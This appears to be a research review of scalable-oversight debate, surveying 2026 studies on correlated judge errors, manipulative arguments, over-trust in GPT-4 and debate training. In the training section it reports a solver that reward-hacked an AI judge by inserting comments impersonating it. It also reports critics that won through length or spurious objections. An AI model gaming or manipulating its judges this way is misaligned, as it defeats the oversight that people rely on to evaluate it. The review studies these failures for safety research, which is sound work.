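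Which assumption fails depends on why the errors are correlated. Errors may cluster on questions that most people get wrong, such as the one about the caffeine trial with the high dropout rate. The assumption that most raters favour the right answer on every question then fails, though Theorem 6.2 still holds. If instead all the raters have just read the same misleading news story, their average can differ from the question's usual probability. This violates the independence that the theorem requires.

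### Mistakes on the same questions

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked each of 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. The judges' success depended much more on the question than on the judge. The odds that judges gave to the right answer were 2.3 times as high for a question one standard deviation easier than average, but only 1.3 times as high for a judge one standard deviation better than average.

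The spread of the judges' scores gives a rough estimate of c. If all 48 questions were equally hard and errors were independent, scores around 74 percent would have a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. In one of the study's two groups it was only 4 points, which suggests that most judges got the same questions right and the same ones wrong. If s is the standard deviation of the scores, then

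c ≈ 1 − 48s² / (p(1 − p)),

which is about 0.6 for this group. The other group had a standard deviation of 6 points, which gives about 0.1. The published figures are rounded, so both estimates are loose, but they count against any assumption that each question has the same chance of being misjudged. They do not show that raters depend on one another once the question is fixed.

Shared circumstances, such as which debater speaks first, can also lead judges to make the same error. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each judged one debate about a detective story. They named the real culprit 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing that person spoke first, and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. Each of the four stories was always debated in the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain part of the gap.

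Either way, the influence affects everyone who judges the same debate. If half of all debates have a success rate of 63 percent and half have 41 percent, c is about 0.05. A large panel's average would then be about 11 points from the overall rate of 52 percent, and adding more judges would not bring it closer. In debates with the lower rate, the panel's majority vote would usually name the wrong suspect.

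The same experiment tested whether manipulative arguments could change verdicts. They moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only debates in which the manipulation swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an arbitrary rhetorical trick might have a smaller effect. But the effect might have been larger if they had trained the debaters to persuade people or tailored the arguments to individual judges.

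This result weakens the assumption that each question has a fixed probability p(z), unless the wording is fixed too. A researcher who writes the base computation can fix the wording, but in recursive debate and in Theorem 7.2, debater A writes the subclaims or the plan and so chooses the wording. At K = 2, a shift of 8.6 percentage points on every question could change the probability of a false verdict by up to 17 points, enough to raise it from one in three to one in two.

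None of these experiments shows how consistently one person answers the same question over time, or whether that person's answers on different days are independent draws. The detective-story judges each gave one verdict, and Recchia and colleagues repeated their questions only after the judges had received new information. Repetition inside the base computation would depend on that independence if M reused a small pool of raters.

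### Panels of AI judges

Researchers can put far more questions to AI judges than to human ones. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 language models answered three sets of questions about what a short text implies. All 32 disagreed with the human reference answer on 38 questions in one set, eight in another and four in the third. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such questions in each set would be far below one. According to the paper, some questions may be harder than others, which would produce the same clustering without any shared flaw in the models.

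The variance formula also implies that n votes with correlation c are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent votes. The numbers in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), another study of AI panels, would correspond to a c of about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

*SLMJury* (2026) uses the same variance formula to explain why panels of small language models gained so little from voting. The best of ten three-model panels judged 89.61 percent of answers correctly, compared with 89.55 percent for the best single model. Using models from different companies may not help much either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across companies and across two kinds of AI judge. These results weaken the independence assumption for automated judges, but are only indirect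 evidence about people.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

The judges in the Recchia study oversaw GPT-4. For each question, they gave a first estimate, saw GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI tools, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Its answers were right 75 percent of the time. Half of the judges also received suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

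Final accuracy was 73 percent with the suggestions and 74 percent without them, so neither group did better than someone who always accepted GPT-4's answer. After their research, judges were on average more confident in that answer than before, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The research still helped somewhat, because judges moved further towards GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong.

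These errors are systematic, since everyone saw the same wrong answer and tended to move towards it. The study therefore weakens the assumption that most raters favour the right answer on every question and, at least for specialist questions put to non-specialists, the assumption that people err on only a small share ε of questions. The error rate of 26 percent is far above the 1 percent used in the examples of Irving's overwriting rule.

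Recchia and colleagues tested a single adviser, not a full debate with an opponent, and they warn that their results provide little evidence about stronger oversight methods. A critic might have supplied the contradicting evidence that the judges failed to find. But UK AISI proposes giving raters more time as one remedy, and in this experiment the extra time made judges more confident in wrong answers.

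### Debate among people with mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct such beliefs in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements on ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each. Across five experiments, 507 people gave verdicts. In each condition, about half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

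| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI adviser defends one statement | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate with one human judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement for single judges was statistically significant, but their initial accuracy was unusually low. Their final score of 57.6 percent is only nine points above the 48.5 percent of first answers that were right across all the human experiments. The result supports the idea that an opponent can reduce systematic error, but only weakly supports the assumption that judges beat 50 percent by some margin on every question. If that margin were 7.6 points on every question, as it was on average, and errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 180 raters to be right 98 percent of the time, compared with nine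 if each rater were right 80 percent of the time. Even with this average, most people could still be wrong on many questions.

The vote results come from regrouping individual answers. In the combined sample, 61.3 percent of individual judges were right. If three such judges erred independently and every question were equally hard, their majority would be right 66.7 percent of the time. The observed majorities were right 62.5 percent of the time, as we would expect if errors were correlated. However, the published percentages imply only about 72 groups, so chance could easily explain the difference.

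Discussion did not make people more accurate. In the discussion groups, 63.0 percent were right after the debate and 62.2 percent after discussing it. This is evidence against another of UK AISI's proposed remedies, though the groups were small and their discussions lasted at most ten minutes.

The researchers also used AI models as judges, giving some of them false beliefs through their instructions. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy under any method. In panels of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. In panels of different models, minority judges were more likely to abandon a wrong answer, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, so it is unclear which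 kind of diversity helped. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in mixed panels.

### Separating poor discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, describes two ways in which a judge can do badly. It assumes that each claim gives the judge an impression of some strength. The strengths follow one bell curve for false claims and another, centred higher, for true ones. The judge accepts a claim if the impression is above a threshold. The distance between the two curves, measured in standard deviations, is

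d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, F is the share of false claims that the judge accepts, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

Suppose one judge accepts 84 percent of true claims and 16 percent of false ones, while another accepts 98 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones. Both have a d′ of about 2, so they are about equally good at telling true claims from false ones, but the second judge has a much lower threshold for accepting a claim. A dishonest debater's false claims would pass half of the second judge's checks. Training that judge to recognise better evidence may do little good if the main problem is that the judge accepts claims too readily.

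The forum proposal for an AI agent that flags manipulative subclaims would apply this model within each debate. Besides choosing a winner, judges would rate the truth of every subclaim and state their confidence. A related measure, meta-d′, describes how well a judge's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. If meta-d′ is well below d′, weighting votes by confidence will help less than it should.

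These measures would show whether a debate makes judges more discerning or only more inclined to accept claims. But computing them over different subclaims does not establish that errors are independent. A judge who accepts 16 percent of false claims might have a 16 percent chance of accepting each one, or might always accept the same 16 percent. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to put the same claims to many judges, and to the same judges more than once.

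### When debaters train against the judge

The theoretical models usually fix the judge's error rate before the debate starts. In training, however, debaters learn which arguments win, and this can change the questions and arguments that reach the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition mathematics problems and rewarded it based on the verdicts of a smaller model, which they did not train. They knew the right answers but did not use them as rewards in these runs.

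Each reward was the average of eight independent verdicts sampled from a fixed model reading the same text, so the judge was close to an ideal stochastic oracle. Yet when the solver trained without an opponent, its reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. Averaging independent verdicts did not help, because it only gave a more precise estimate of the judge's mistaken preference.

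In the debate version, another copy of the model criticised each solution, and the judge read both. For much longer than without a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the truth about as closely as they had at the start. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without a critic and 77.3 percent when the true answers served as rewards. This supports the hope that an opponent can keep the judge's error rate from growing during training.

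But the benefit depended on limiting the critic's statements to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A small ε measured before training is therefore weak evidence that ε will be small afterwards.

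Other experiments with AI judges had mixed results. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, found that solutions became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of its problems before training, which they think led the researchers to weaken it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, selected the outputs that the judge preferred instead of retraining the debaters. This could also exploit the judge's weaknesses, but more rounds of debate reduced the effect.

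Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise used AI judges and no training. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models, compared with hearing only the proposer. In those three, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting right ones barely changed. In signal detection terms, the critic made the judge better at telling right solutions from wrong ones, not just more likely to reject solutions in general.

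The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections. In one combination where the critic did not help, the judge checked the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. A later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds that the judge has to be above a certain level of ability.

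In the successful combinations, the judge's performance closely matched the critic's. This improves accuracy when the critic is good, but it suggests that the judge may also adopt the critic's mistakes. Theoretical protocols use the judge as a separate check on the debaters, and that check is much weaker if the judge follows one of them.

### Training judges, widening panels and choosing questions

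Research on courts gives some reason to doubt one possible defence of debate, that trained judges would do better than paid volunteers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on human and automated decisions in court, lists experiments in which jurors and professional magistrates showed confirmation bias, were swayed by irrelevant starting figures and neglected base rates. Checklists may still help, since the detective-story study cites work in which structured aids reduced the differences between judges. That reduction means less random error, but it does not show that the judges' shared errors became smaller.

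Training people to notice manipulation might address those shared errors more directly. In the detective-story experiment, only 30 percent of judges correctly identified the manipulative side. They chose that side 48 percent of the time, while the other judges chose it 63 percent of the time. Judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who did not. Judges were not randomly assigned to these groups, so the differences may simply reflect how careful they were.

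Wider panels are more promising for people than for AI models, because voting did improve slightly on single human judges in the Carro experiments. Recruiting people with different training might lower c, but if debate needs c below 0.002, even a large reduction from the levels estimated here would not be enough. Protocols that need only a majority on each question can tolerate some correlation, as long as few questions mislead most of the panel.

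The choice of questions is important. In the Carro experiments, keeping only the answers given with at least 85 percent confidence raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75.0 percent, which supports the idea that people can partly recognise which questions they are good at. However, only 27.6 percent of the answers met that threshold. A dishonest debater could also steer the debate towards questions on which judges are confidently mistaken, as many judges in the Recchia study were after their research.

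Defenders can also point out that a well-designed debate should end in a question far easier than "who committed the crime?" or "is this legal argument valid?" People may be right 99 percent of the time about whether a cited trial reports its dropout rate. None of these experiments tests human judges on such final questions. UK AISI has called for trials of prover-estimator debate with human participants, and for experiments on how small disturbances change the outcome of oversight protocols. Such trials could measure the judges' errors on narrow questions and how far those errors spread.
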